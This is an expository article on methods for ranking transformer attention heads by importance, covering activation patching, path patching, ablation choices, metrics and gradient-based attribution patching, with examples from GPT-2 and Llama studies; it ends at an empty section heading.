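# Ranking attention heads by importance: the methods, where they agree, and what they cost to compute

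## Attention heads and what it means for one to matter

An attention head is one of the parallel units inside an attention layer of a transformer, the neural network architecture behind large language models. A model has from about a hundred heads to many thousands, and researchers want to know which of them produce a given behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. To rank the heads, they score each one for that behaviour and sort by score. This is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by the computations inside it. A good ranking saves a lot of labour, since a person can study a dozen heads closely but not ten thousand. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced one sentence-completion behaviour of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, to 26 heads and worked out roughly what most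 of them did. Rankings also have practical uses. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews work that suppresses toxic output by intervening on selected heads.

Several methods rank attention heads by importance, and their rankings do not always agree. Some of the disagreement is approximation error, and some arises because "important" can mean at least three things for a head.

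### Inside one head

A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of *n* tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token position it holds a vector of *d* numbers. Together these vectors form the residual stream, which every layer uses to compute something and then adds the result back to. Most parts of a layer work on each position separately, and attention heads are the parts that move information from one position to another.

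Katz and Wolf (2024), in *Reversed Attention*, write out the computation for a single head. Stack the residual stream vectors into a matrix $X$ with one row per token. The head multiplies $X$ by three learned matrices to get queries, keys and values:

$$Q = XW_Q, \quad K = XW_K, \quad V = XW_V$$

Each row of these is a shorter vector, of length $d_{head}$. In a standard transformer this is *d* divided by the number of heads in the layer, which for Llama-3.1-8B gives 4,096 / 32 = 128. The head then compares every query with every key:

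$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}\right)$$

An entry of $QK^\top$ is large when the query at one position matches the key at another. Before the softmax, a mask sets the entries for later tokens to minus infinity, so that a position can draw only on itself and on what came before. The softmax turns each row into positive weights that sum to one. Row *i* of the attention matrix $A$ therefore gives the share that position *i* takes from each earlier position. Finally the head mixes the values in those shares and maps the mixture back to length *d* with an output projection $W_O$:

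$$\mathrm{head} = A\,V\,W_O$$

The layer sums the outputs of all its heads and adds the sum to the residual stream.

The query and key matrices determine where a head takes information from, and the value and output matrices determine what it writes. The final sum of the heads' outputs matters just as much for ranking, because it lets a researcher remove one head's term, or replace it with a different vector, without changing the other heads in that layer.

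GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues found three heads in the model's late layers that they call name mover heads. At the last position, these heads place an average attention weight of 0.59 on the name of the person who receives the drink, and they write a vector that raises the model's score for that name.

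A model's total number of heads is its number of layers times the number of heads per layer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists both numbers for Meta's Llama models, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists them for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a current model with 1.6 trillion parameters.

| Model | Layers × heads per layer | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 × 12 | 144 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 × 25 | 1,200 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 × 32 | 1,024 |
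| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 × 64 | 5,120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 × 128 | 7,808 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 126 × 128 | 16,128 |

These are counts of query heads. The Llama models have only 8 sets of keys and values per layer, so in the 8B model four heads share each set, though every head still has its own attention matrix and output. Some layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro depart further from the equations above. They compress the keys and values by a factor of four and then select 1,024 of the compressed entries for each query, so a column of the attention matrix no longer corresponds to a single token.

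### The forward pass, the backward pass and the metric

The forward pass is the computation from tokens to prediction. At its end, the model turns the last position's vector into one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Measuring how much a head matters requires a metric, which is a single number computed from this output. For the sentence about Mary and John, the usual metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small over 100,000 sentences of this kind, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

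The choice of metric can change the ranking. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most. It is close to linear in the residual stream, so contributions from different heads roughly add up, and a head that raises the logits of both names equally has no effect on it. Probability is less reliable, because adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy is coarser still, because a head that contributes a fair amount without changing any answer from wrong to right scores zero. The logit difference can mislead when the model starts out giving the wrong name a much higher logit, because an intervention that merely damages the model will lower that logit and look like an improvement.

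The backward pass starts from a number at the output and applies the chain rule back through the layers to compute the derivative of that number with respect to every intermediate vector. In training, this number is the loss, which measures how far the output is from a target. For ranking heads, it can be the loss or the metric.

Write $a$ for a head's output, $M$ for the metric, and suppose the head's output changes by $\delta$. The true effect is $M(a+\delta) - M(a)$, and finding it takes another forward pass with the changed output in place. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, set beside it the estimate that the gradient supplies:

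$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

This method is attractive because one backward pass gives $\nabla_a M$ for all heads together. However, the right-hand side is a linear approximation. It is accurate for small changes, and replacing a head's output entirely may not be a small change.

### Three senses of "important"

Most of the methods need a clean prompt that produces the behaviour and a matching corrupted prompt, which is the same text altered so that the behaviour goes away. With the sentence above as the clean prompt, a corrupted one could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Changing that one word makes "John" the right answer, so the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" should turn negative. Wang and colleagues instead put three unrelated random names into the sentence, which leaves no right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that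 such a comparison can only find heads that deal with whatever differs between the two prompts. A head that detects that some name should come next does the same thing on both versions of the Mary and John sentence, so it will appear unimportant.

Given the pair, a head might be important because removing it harms the answer. The test is to run the model on the clean prompt, replace the head's output with zero, its average, or its value on the corrupted prompt, and see whether the metric falls. A head might also be important because restoring it brings back the answer. The test is then to run the model on the corrupted prompt, give this one head its output from the clean prompt, and see whether the model answers "Mary". Finally, a head might belong to a small group that is enough by itself, so that the model still answers "Mary" when every head outside the group has lost its information.

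These three measurements don't all measure the same quantity, as a toy case from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. Two heads feed a later component that works only if both supply the right input. Removing either head breaks the answer, but restoring just one in the corrupted run does nothing, because the other still carries the corrupted value. If either input is enough, removing one head has no effect, because the other still supplies the right input, and restoring either head recovers the answer.

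Real models contain the second arrangement. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, compensated. Judging the name movers as a group by removal would therefore suggest that they hardly matter, even though they write the answer. The compensation is usually less complete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues in which backup components made up for about 70% of the loss, so the original head would still be visible, but with a much lower score.

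Heads can also have negative effects. Two heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the correct name, and removing their input raises the metric. Such heads rank near the top when sorted by the size of their effect but near the bottom when sorted by its signed value, so two rankings can differ for this reason alone.

The third sense, being enough, applies to a set of heads and doesn't divide neatly into a score for each one. Wang and colleagues kept their 26 heads and replaced all the others with their average outputs on the random-name sentences. The logit difference stayed at 87% of the full model's, a gap of 0.46. They then tried a smaller set, without the backup heads and the negative heads, and it came closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1.

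### Yardsticks for a ranking

A common way to judge a ranking that takes little compute is to compare it with the scores from activation patching, which swaps a head's output between the two prompts and measures the change in the metric. The comparison can correlate the scores themselves (Pearson), correlate the rank orders (Spearman), or count how many of the top 20 heads the two lists share. Zhang and Wang report the relative error on the top five components.

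Different measures of agreement can give very different impressions of the same data. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares the basic gradient estimate with activation patching in Llama-3.1-70B. The Pearson correlation was 0.983 and the top-20 lists overlapped by 95%, but the Spearman correlation was only 0.60. This is probably because most of the 5,120 heads have effects near zero, and the Spearman correlation counts differences in their order as heavily as differences among heads with larger effects. The lower Spearman correlation matters little for choosing a short list of important heads, but it might matter for deciding which heads are safe to ignore.

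Katz and Wolf evaluate rankings without treating patching results as the truth. Their unmasking test sets the output of every head to zero, which ruins the model's answers, then restores the heads one by one in ranked order. The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of heads restored. If accuracy jumped from 0 to 1 after the first tenth of the heads and stayed there, the score would be 0.9. Restoring heads in random order scored 0.19 for GPT-2 XL on one task that asks for capital cities. The test comes closest to the third sense of importance because it measures what a small group of heads can do without the rest. However, it puts the model in a state far from normal operation. Wang and colleagues found that setting outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant.

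Faithfulness is a measure of the subset of heads kept at the end. In Wang and colleagues' notation, let $F(M)$ be the average metric of the full model $M$, and $F(C)$ the average when only the subset $C$ works normally. The subset is faithful if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. A faithful subset can still leave out heads the model uses, such as backups, so Wang and colleagues also test for completeness. A subset is complete if it and the full model still perform alike after any group of heads $K$ is removed from both. Their 26 heads passed when they chose $K$ at random or by type of head. When they searched for the worst $K$, they found groups that produced a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

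### The test tasks

The sentence about Mary and John is an example of indirect object identification, or IOI. The text mentions two people, one of them gives something, and the model must name the other. IOI has become a standard test because Wang and colleagues mapped the heads involved in such detail that later methods can be checked against their results.

The Greater-Than task comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). The prompt reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and a valid continuation is any two-digit number above 32. Many answers are right, so the metric has to cover a range of tokens. In factual recall, the model completes a statement about the world. The example in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) is "The Eiffel Tower is in".

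In-context learning tasks differ from all of these because the prompt never states the task. It lists worked examples, and the model has to infer the rule. An *n*-shot prompt contains *n* examples. A 2-shot country-capital prompt pairs Spain with Madrid and Italy with Rome, then gives a third country without its capital. An antonym prompt pairs words with their opposites in the same way. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, assembled more than 40 such tasks. Their corrupted prompts keep the words but shuffle the answers among the examples, so that there is no rule to infer. Katz and Wolf drew on this collection and also posed some of the relations as plain sentences ("The capital city of Sierra Leone is"), where the wording names the relation.

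### Four ways to score a head

The attention matrix is the easiest part of a head to inspect, but *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) and *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) showed that large attention weights in text classifiers are an unreliable guide to what drives the output. Most of that debate concerned simple pre-transformer classifiers, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes. But Katz and Wolf found that ranking GPT-2 XL's heads by the size of their attention matrices also did worse than random order on all six 5-shot tasks in their main comparison.

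Four approaches remain. The first intervenes on each head in turn and records the change in the metric, which gives direct evidence but requires at least one forward pass per head. The second uses the gradient from a backward pass to estimate all those effects at once, with corrections for cases where the linear approximation is inaccurate. The third, proposed by Katz and Wolf, also uses the backward pass but needs no corrupted prompt. The derivatives of the loss with respect to a head's raw attention scores form a triangular matrix of the same shape as $A$, which they call reversed attention, and the norm of that matrix is the head's score. The fourth scores heads together, because they can compensate for and depend on each other, and looks for the set that performs the task.

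## The case for intervening on each head

Researchers who rank heads by intervention object that observing a model run doesn't show whether a head affects the output. A head can attend to the word a human reader would pick out and still have no influence on the answer, because nothing later in the model uses what it writes. Kadem and Zheng accept attention patterns as a source of hypotheses, but they hold that causal claims need causal evidence, which researchers can get by changing the head and measuring the effect on the model's output. Researchers call the change ablation when it removes the head's own contribution by replacing it with zero, an average or a value from another prompt.

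*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) raises a similar objection to probing classifiers, which are small models trained to read a linguistic property from a network's internal vectors. A classifier may succeed by using information that the network itself never uses. Tests of a model's answers show what the model does, but not which parts of the network produce that behavior.

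Intervention also works better on a language model than in medicine. A researcher can run the same sentence through the same model twice, changing a single head in between, and the difference between the outputs is the effect of that change on that sentence. Medical trials compare groups of patients and estimate an average effect, because no doctor can observe the same patient with and without a drug at the same time.

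### Total, direct and indirect effect

Vig and colleagues borrowed causal mediation from the study of treatments. In their example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the mediator. In a language model, the drug corresponds to an edit to the prompt, the mediator to a head, and the outcome to the metric.

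They measured gender bias as a ratio of two probabilities. In their worked example, the model gives "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1% after "The nurse said that", so the ratio of "he" to "she" is 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to 13.1.

Write $x$ for the original prompt, $x'$ for the edited one, $z(x)$ for the head's state on $x$, and $y(x, z)$ for the metric when the model reads $x$ with the head set to $z$. For a single prompt, the effects are:

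$$\text{total} = \frac{y(x', z(x'))}{y(x, z(x))} - 1$$

$$\text{direct} = \frac{y(x', z(x))}{y(x, z(x))} - 1$$

$$\text{indirect} = \frac{y(x, z(x'))}{y(x, z(x))} - 1$$

Comparing the two prompts with no other change gives the total effect, which is about 93 for the nurse example. Editing the prompt while holding the head at its original state gives the direct effect, because any resulting change must bypass the head. Keeping the original prompt but setting the head to the state it would have had on the edited prompt gives the indirect effect. The head's score is its average indirect effect over many prompts.

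For attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with "was caring" and "was screaming" as the possible continuations. A model that assumes nurses are women will favour "was caring". The edit swaps "she" for "he". They transferred the head's attention weights from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence, but not its values. Leaving out the values makes little difference here, because only the last word differs, so the earlier words have the same values in both sentences. With other prompts it could matter a lot, since a head that keeps its attention pattern but passes on different content would score zero.

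On Winobias, a collection of such sentences, the swap raised the ratio by an average of 25% in GPT-2 small, compared with 7% in a copy with random weights. A few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the rest. When Vig and colleagues built a group greedily, adding whichever head increased the effect most, 10 heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144 at once. The 25% average overstates the model's consistency because they had dropped every sentence with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the others, leaving 87 of 160. Over all 160, the average was 11.5%.

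Scoring heads one at a time makes most sense if their separate effects sum to their joint effect, and in this study they nearly did. Across the GPT-2 models, the two differed by between 0.7% and 11.3%. But for individual neurons in GPT-2 small, tested on a related set of prompts, the separate effects summed to 4.0 while the joint effect was 112.3. Researchers therefore need to check additivity for each task and type of component.

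### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching transfers a head's whole output, where Vig and colleagues transferred only its attention weights. Take the sentence about Mary and John as the clean prompt, and the version with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave" as the corrupted one. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, store every head's output and record the metric.
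2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and do the same.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with the stored clean output. Let all later layers compute as usual.
4. Record the metric, undo the change and go on to the next head.
5. Average each head's effect over many prompt pairs and sort.

The usual score is the share of the lost performance that the patch restores:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{M_{\text{patched}}(h) - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

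When $M$ is the logit difference, a score of 1 means patching this one head restores the full preference for "Mary", and 0 means the patch leaves $M$ unchanged. A negative score means the head's clean output pushes the model further from "Mary".

Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* reports how well this works on GPT-2 small. They averaged over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its score lay at least two standard deviations from the mean. Every head they detected was among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified by more laborious means. But the list was far from complete. With logit difference as the metric, it included only one of the three name movers, the heads that write the answer.

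The choice of corrupted prompt seems to be responsible. Zhang and Nanda had changed the second "John" to "Mary", as in the example above. When they instead changed the two names in the opening clause, they found all three name movers with almost every variant of the method. They attribute this to different edits tracing different information. In their account, changing the names while keeping their positions fixed picks out the places where the model handles the names themselves.

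### Noising and denoising

The procedure above, called denoising, copies clean values into a corrupted run. Noising copies a corrupted value into the clean run. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models (models that grade text), treats noising as a measure of necessity and denoising as a measure of sufficiency. The library uses noising by default.

Noising and denoising can put the same head at opposite ends of their rankings, even when both measurements are correct. Heimersheim and Nanda give a made-up example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising the head removes "Nobel" from the neuron's input and ruins the answer,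 so the head gets a high score. Denoising the head supplies "Nobel", but "Peace" is still missing, so the head scores zero.

Denoising the neuron, however, restores the answer completely, because its stored output already includes the results of everything computed before it. Denoising therefore favors late components and underrates early ones that work only in combination with another component. Noising underrates heads that have backups.

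The two directions give the same effect for a head when

$$M(\text{clean}) - M(\text{clean, head corrupted}) = M(\text{corrupted, head clean}) - M(\text{corrupted})$$

This condition means that the head's contribution must not depend on what the rest of the model is doing. In the Nobel example, the left side is large and the right side is zero. Vig and colleagues needed the same condition to show that the total effect is the sum of a direct part and an indirect part, and they found that it roughly held for the top heads in GPT-2 small. The direction of patching would therefore probably have made little difference on their task.

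Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising, so some of their conclusions about prompts and metrics may not carry over to noising.

### What to put in the head's place

Zero is the easiest value to substitute for a head's output because it requires no second prompt. A 2019 study by Michel and colleagues (reviewed by Kadem and Zheng) used it to test the 144 heads of BERT, an early transformer, and found that most contributed little. But substituting zero also removes any constant part of the output that later layers rely on.

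Replacing a head's output with its mean keeps the constant part of the output, along with any information shared by all the prompts in the mean. Mean ablation can therefore remove quite different information in two papers, depending on which prompts were averaged. Wang and colleagues took the mean over sentences with three unrelated names. In ordinary sentences from the task, one name always occurs twice, and the model uses that repetition to find the answer, so a mean over those sentences would have preserved it. They also took a separate mean for each sentence template to keep information about grammar at each position intact.

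A resampled value is the head's output on one particular corrupted prompt. It has the advantage of being a vector the model really produced, but it carries specific information that may be wrong. A mean gives the later heads no name to work from, whereas a resampled value can point them to "John", so the measured drop can include the damage caused by the wrong name. Heimersheim and Nanda still recommend corrupted prompts in most situations, because a researcher can choose what differs between the prompts and hold everything else fixed. Setting the output to zero offers no such control, and a mean offers it only through the choice of prompts to average over.

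### The metric and the sign of a score

Probability has a further weakness for ranking, which is that it can hide heads that work against the right answer, such as the two in GPT-2 small (10.7 and 11.10 in the usual notation of layer and head). In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the model gave the original answer an average probability of 0.03. A probability can't go below zero, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The cut-off for detection was a score of −0.027, and head 11.10 got −0.022. With three unrelated names as the corrupted prompt, the probability started at 0.0005 and both heads disappeared from the results. The logit difference has no such floor and found both. (Noising might suffer less from this problem, since the clean probability starts at about a half and has room to rise when an opposing head loses its input.)

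Even a good metric can mislead if researchers discard the sign of its scores. Ranking by absolute value is a good way to find heads that matter in either direction, as long as the table keeps the sign. Without it, heads 10.7 and 11.10 appear among the name movers as though they did the same job, and someone who strengthens the top heads to strengthen the behaviour will also strengthen heads that oppose it. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) clips negative scores to zero in its plots, which makes opposing heads look as though they have no effect.

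The sign of a head's effect also matters when judging groups of heads. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a group can seem to recover all of a model's performance when it contains half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones. A head's sign can also change when other heads are removed. After Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers, head 10.7 went from lowering the logit difference to raising it.

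### Path patching

A plain patching score covers every route by which a head influences the answer. An early head may score highly without ever touching the logits itself, because a later head reads what it wrote. Wang and colleagues designed path patching to separate the routes. They pick a sender, which is the head under test, and a receiver, which can be the final residual stream or the query, key or value input of a later head. Then they proceed as follows:

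1. Run the original prompt and the altered prompt, and store the activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt with the sender's output from the altered prompt, and hold every other head at its original output. Record what arrives at the receiver.
3. Run the original prompt once more with the recorded input at the receiver, let everything after it compute normally, and measure the logit difference.

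Holding the other heads still cuts every route that passes through one of them. What remains is the sender's direct influence on the receiver.

Wang and colleagues started from the output and worked backwards. With the final residual stream as receiver, the three name movers and the two opposing heads had the largest effects. They then took the name movers' queries as receiver and found four heads in layers 7 and 8. These attend mostly to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name, so the team called them S-inhibition heads (S for subject). Tracing the values of those four heads led to four more. From the second "John", two of these attend to the first "John" and two attend to the token just after it. One step further back, the team found heads that copy information from each token to the next.

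Path patching shows how heads connect, which no single list of scores can do. A ranking by total effect would contain both name movers and S-inhibition heads, but it would not show that the S-inhibition heads work through the name movers. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a subtler case. Suppose head A affects the output, and head B reads from A and also affects the output. B might be relaying information from A, or A might act directly while B strengthens or weakens the signal. Plain patching gives the same result in both cases, but path patching can distinguish them.

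The drawback is that each receiver now has its own ranking, and someone has to choose the receivers. Freezing the other heads also removes their interactions. Wang and colleagues went back to ordinary patching when they studied what the S-inhibition heads write, because the later name movers depend on earlier ones.

### Scoring heads by the task they carry

For in-context learning tasks, Todd and colleagues wanted to find the heads that carry the task itself, such as "give the opposite", as distinct from heads that carry a particular word. Their procedure begins with 10-shot prompts $P_t$ for a task $t$, keeping only prompts that the model answers correctly. For head $j$ in layer $\ell$, they average the output $a_{\ell j}$ at the last token:

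$$\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

The averaging washes out the words of any single prompt and keeps what the prompts have in common. They then take a prompt $\tilde{p}$ with shuffled answers, overwrite the head's output with this mean, and record how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rises:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

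Here $f(\tilde{p})[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$. CIE stands for causal indirect effect. The head's final score, the average indirect effect or AIE, comes from averaging twice, first over the shuffled prompts of each task and then over all tasks. With $\mathbb{E}$ for a plain average:

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{p}}\big[\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p})\big]\Big]$$

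A task's function vector is the sum of the highest-scoring heads' mean outputs on that task. The sum includes 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J (6 billion parameters), 20 of 1,024 in Llama 2 7B and 100 of 5,120 in Llama 2 70B, or about 2% of the heads in each model.

This is denoising with a mean as the replacement value and probability as the metric. The floor on probability is probably less of a problem here than in Zhang and Nanda's runs. GPT-J still answers 39% of the shuffled prompts correctly on six representative tasks, so opposing heads have some room to lower the probability. Because the scores are averaged over tasks, a head that is vital for translation but useless for everything else will get a modest score.

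Todd and colleagues then tested the selected heads in a setting not used for scoring. They gave the model a query word with no examples and added the function vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers. On the six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 70B, counting only queries that the model gets right when it has ten examples. These gains would be hard to explain if the patching scores were just an artefact of the patched run.

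### Unnatural activations and chosen prompts

The suspicion is still reasonable. If an intervention puts the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, the model's behaviour may reveal little about normal use. *reward-lens* describes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction. Zhang and Nanda found a similar problem with a once popular way of corrupting prompts by adding random noise to the vectors of the key tokens.

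On clean prompts, the name movers placed an average attention of 0.58 on the right name. When Zhang and Nanda swapped one name for another, the heads kept their normal pattern with the two names exchanged. When they added noise instead, the attention split between the names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. Noise also distorted the heads' scores. Head 0.10 normally helps with this task by signalling that a name has occurred before, but under noise it scored as harmful.

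Defenders of intervention reply that this is an argument for better replacement values, and they have some evidence. After a name swap, restoring the S-inhibition heads' values recovered the whole logit difference (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) and nearly restored the name movers' usual attention. After noise, restoring the same heads' values recovered only 0.49. So a patched run can behave normally if the prompts are natural.

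Swapping in a head's output from another prompt uses vectors that the model really produced, but the combination may be new, since the head is responding to one sentence and the rest of the model to another. A head's mean output may not match its output on any prompt. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, and they tested no model above 6 billion parameters. The objection is a serious problem for zero ablation and noise. It looks fairly weak against swaps between closely matched prompts, but it hasn't been refuted.

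A patching score also depends on the pair of prompts, and this is harder to avoid. Yang and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B short word patterns to complete, following either an ABA or an ABB rule. Suppose one prompt follows ABA and ends with "sun pen", and a second follows ABB and ends with "pen sun", so the answer to both is "sun". If a head carries the rule, moving its output from the second prompt into the first should produce "pen", which is wrong for both prompts. At the last position, patching with this pair gave high scores to heads in the intermediate layers. Yang and colleagues then used a second prompt that follows ABA and ends with "pen sun", so the two prompts shared a rule but had different answers. The high scores now went to heads in later layers, although the task, the model and the run that received the patch were the same.

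Wang and colleagues got similarly different numbers from a single group of heads. They patched all four S-inhibition heads at once, using sentences that altered the information about the repeated name, the information about its position, or both. The resulting logit differences were:

| Information about the name | Position unchanged | Position inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
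| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Names exchanged | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Depending on the prompts, these four heads are worth 1.78, 4.54 or 6.71 points of logit difference.

Heimersheim and Nanda regard this dependence as the main attraction of the method. A well-chosen prompt pair lets researchers test a precise question, and a table like this one shows that the S-inhibition heads mostly transmit a position, which a single all-purpose score could not show. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using several corrupted prompts and making no claims about prompts outside the tested kind. This approach suits someone who wants to understand a mechanism, but a ranking of "the most important heads for indirect object identification" is incomplete unless it specifies a prompt pair, a direction of patching, a replacement value and a metric. A method that needs less compute and reproduces the ranking from one set-up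 may well fail to reproduce the ranking from another.

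## The case for estimating a head's effect from gradients

Patching every head measures each effect directly, but most of the computation goes into heads that do almost nothing. Researchers who favour gradients argue that one backward pass can estimate the effects of all the heads at once, accurately enough to show which few are worth testing further. Most don't claim that the estimates can replace patching. Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, which introduced the best-known version of the method, presents it as a fast way to generate hypotheses for stricter tests.

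### A mask on every head

Gradient scores for heads began as a way to make transformers smaller. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) wanted to delete heads from an English-to-French translation model with 16 heads per attention layer and from a BERT model tuned to judge how two sentences relate logically. Testing every combination of heads would have taken far too long, so they needed a score to rank the heads.

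They multiplied each head's output $a_h$ by a mask variable $\xi_h$. A value of 1 leaves the head as it is and a value of 0 removes it. Removing the heads one at a time would take a separate run for each, so they measured how fast the loss $L$ changes when $\xi_h$ moves slightly away from 1:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\,a_h(x)\cdot\nabla_{a_h}L(x)\,\right|$$

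Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the texts $x$. The second form follows from the chain rule, because changing $\xi_h$ by a small amount changes the head's output by that amount times $a_h$. The forward pass gives $a_h$ and the backward pass gives the gradient, so scoring all the heads is no slower than an ordinary training step on the same text. Michel and colleagues then rescaled the scores within each layer, so their final ranking also depends on how a head compares with others in its layer.

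"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" deleted heads in steps of 10%, starting with the lowest scores. The translation model lost 20% of its heads and BERT lost 40% before performance noticeably suffered. Deleting more made performance drop sharply.

*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* compared deleting heads in the gradient order with deleting them in the order given by removing each head separately and measuring the damage. The gradient order was faster to compute and gave better results, which is surprising for an approximation. The metric may partly explain this. For the translation model, the removal order used BLEU, a score for translation quality, and only 8 of the 96 heads in one part of the model changed BLEU by a statistically significant amount when removed. (Half of those 8 raised it.) Much of the removal order was therefore probably noise, whereas the loss, from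 which the gradients are computed, responds to small changes.

*Entropy Meets Importance* (2025), a more recent pruning paper that builds on this score, gives a reason the score suits removing many heads at once. To first order, the total increase in loss can't exceed the sum of the removed heads' scores, so removing the lowest-scoring heads keeps that limit low. The paper also notes a limitation, which is that two heads with very different attention patterns can get similar scores if their outputs are similar.

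Pruning removes the lowest-ranked heads, so the results of Michel and colleagues are good evidence that most low-scoring heads are dispensable on these tasks, but weaker evidence that the highest-scoring heads are in the right order. A researcher trying to explain a behaviour cares about the top of the ranking.

### From the mask to attribution patching

The mask score estimates the effect of shrinking a head's output to zero, so the objections to zero as a replacement value also apply to it. Attribution patching also uses the gradient, but it estimates the effect of replacing the head's output with its output on a corrupted prompt.

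Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, derive the estimate for connections between components, and the same steps work for a head. Treat the metric $M$ as a function of one head's output, with the clean prompt and the rest of the model held fixed. A first-order Taylor expansion around the clean output then gives the estimated effect of the patch, which is the change in the head's output times the gradient:

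$$\hat{\Delta}_h = (a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}})\cdot\nabla_a M(a_{\text{clean}})$$

In practice, the method runs as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store every head's output, as in activation patching.
2. Run a backward pass from the clean metric and store the gradient at every head's output.
3. For each head, subtract the clean output from the corrupted one, multiply the result by the gradient entry by entry, and add up the products over all token positions.

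The last step is the only one that handles heads separately, and it is simple arithmetic.

If $a_{\text{corr}}$ is zero, the formula becomes $-a_{\text{clean}}\cdot\nabla_a M(a_{\text{clean}})$. Its absolute value is Michel and colleagues' mask score for a single prompt, with the metric in place of the loss. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) made this connection when it adapted the mask score to compare with its own patching-based method. The adaptation made the same substitution and allowed corrupted activations as well as zeros.

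Suppose a head's output has only two numbers, (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 1.5) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.3, −0.2). Attribution patching estimates an effect of (−2 × 0.3) + (0.5 × −0.2) = −0.7. If the output is replaced with zero instead, the estimate is (−2 × 0.3) + (−1 × −0.2) = −0.4. A researcher can therefore get rankings for several replacement values from a single gradient, although each ranking applies only to its own replacement value.

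The direction of patching does require a new gradient. The formula above estimates noising, where a corrupted value goes into the clean run. Nanda mainly describes denoising, which needs the gradient from the corrupted run:

$$\hat{\Delta}_h^{\text{denoise}} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})\cdot\nabla_a M(a_{\text{corr}})$$

The two estimates have the same size if the metric is exactly linear in the head's output, but otherwise they can differ a lot. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) tested an improved version of attribution patching on indirect object identification. It looked notably worse for denoising than for noising, and they had no satisfactory explanation for this.

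The choice of metric can also make the method fail completely. Some researchers score a patch by its KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions have moved from the original ones. Syed and colleagues point out that KL divergence is never negative and is zero in the unpatched run, so that run is at a minimum, where every gradient is zero. Every head would therefore get a score of zero, a problem that the logit difference does not have.

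### Why heads suit a linear estimate

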